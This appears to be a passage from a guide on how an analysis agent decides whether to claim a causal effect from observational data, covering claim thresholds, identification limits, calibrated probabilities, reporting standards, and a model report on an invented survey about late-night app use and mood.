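An agent can report several possible effects when the data do not justify choosing one. Zhang and Spirtes treat such a set of values as a legitimate output for an estimator. But a user may want a yes-or-no answer about whether app use affects mood, and the agent then needs a rule for when to give one.

Suppose a correct claim earns 1, a wrong one costs L and silence earns 0. If the claim is correct with probability p, making it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if

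p > L / (1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong claim (L) | Claim only if the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

The first row describes any benchmark that gives no credit for declining and no penalty for a wrong answer. Such a benchmark rewards an agent for always making a claim. Declining may also do harm, for instance if a clinic needs advice and will otherwise do nothing. If the penalty for declining is M, the threshold falls to (L − M) / (1 + L), or 60% when L is 4 and M is 1.

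It is hard to find p because passive data do not limit it unless the agent makes assumptions. Suppose there are only two possible explanations of the association between app use and mood. In one, late app use raises the rate of low mood by 30 points and nothing confounds the two. In the other, chronic pain produces the whole association, as in the E-value example. Both would produce the same rates, so observing those rates does not change the odds between them.

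An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an effect will end with a probability of 90%, and one that starts with even odds will end with 50%. If L is 4, the first should claim an effect and the second should not, although both analysed the same 10,000 records correctly. An agent that required a positive expected score under every possible truth would never claim an effect, because it could never rule out the explanation in which there is no effect.

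A report that gives an 85% probability of a causal effect should explain how the agent arrived at that number. The agent might have based it on how often later trials confirmed similar claims. But that rate depends on how many of the questions tested involved a real effect, so the agent would have to explain why its own question resembles those questions.

The probability might also be a language model's stated confidence. Readers can use it only if somebody has checked how often the model was right when it expressed the same confidence on similar causal questions. Negative controls can help an agent estimate typical bias, but applying that estimate to a new question also requires an assumption. If the agent has no defensible source for the probability, it should leave it out.

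An agent that declines to answer should say whether the sample is too small, the effect is not identifiable, or the conclusion depends on a correlation being exactly zero, because each reason calls for a different next step.

### Reporting standards and a model report

Existing guidelines cover part of what a reader needs. The TARGET statement of 2025 applies to observational studies that imitate a target trial, the randomised trial the researchers would have run if they could. Pearce (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies*, considers the target trial framework very useful for designing a single study when the necessary data exist and statistical adjustment can control confounding. But he argues that it is not the starting point for causal inference in general, which usually combines evidence from many study designs and populations.

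The invented survey may not meet those conditions. It is a single set of answers with no record of when each person began using apps late, so an agent could not say when follow-up in the imagined trial would start. It also lacks some likely confounders. The agent could follow a checklist in full and still have no basis for choosing between its rival explanations, so it should describe them and propose a way to test them. Its report might read:

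> In a survey of 10,000 people, low mood was 30 percentage points more common among people who used social apps late at night than among others (60% against 30%; 95% interval 28 to 32 points). We tested 40 habits for an association with low mood, and this one remains significant after correction for all 40 tests. These data do not show whether late app use lowers mood. Without assumptions about confounding, the effect of everybody using apps late, compared with nobody, could be anything from a 35-point fall in the rate of low mood to a 67-point rise, allowing for sampling error. The effect is between 0 and about 32 points if late app use never improves anyone's mood and if late users would have low mood at least as often as other people with the same app use. We chose both assumptions by judgement, and the survey cannot test them. Late app use may break sleep, which then lowers mood. Alternatively,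 both may result from poor sleep, or from loneliness or earlier depression, which the survey did not record. A hidden cause about as closely associated with app use and mood as broken sleep is could explain the whole association. We have no tested record on similar questions, so we give no probability that the effect is real. A trial could block social apps at night for a random half of 460 volunteers who now use them late. If late use accounts for the full 30 points, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect even if half of the blocked group got round the block. A clear difference would show that blocking the apps improves mood. If there were none, an effect of that size would be unlikely, but the trial would not show whether poor sleep or a hidden cause explains the association.
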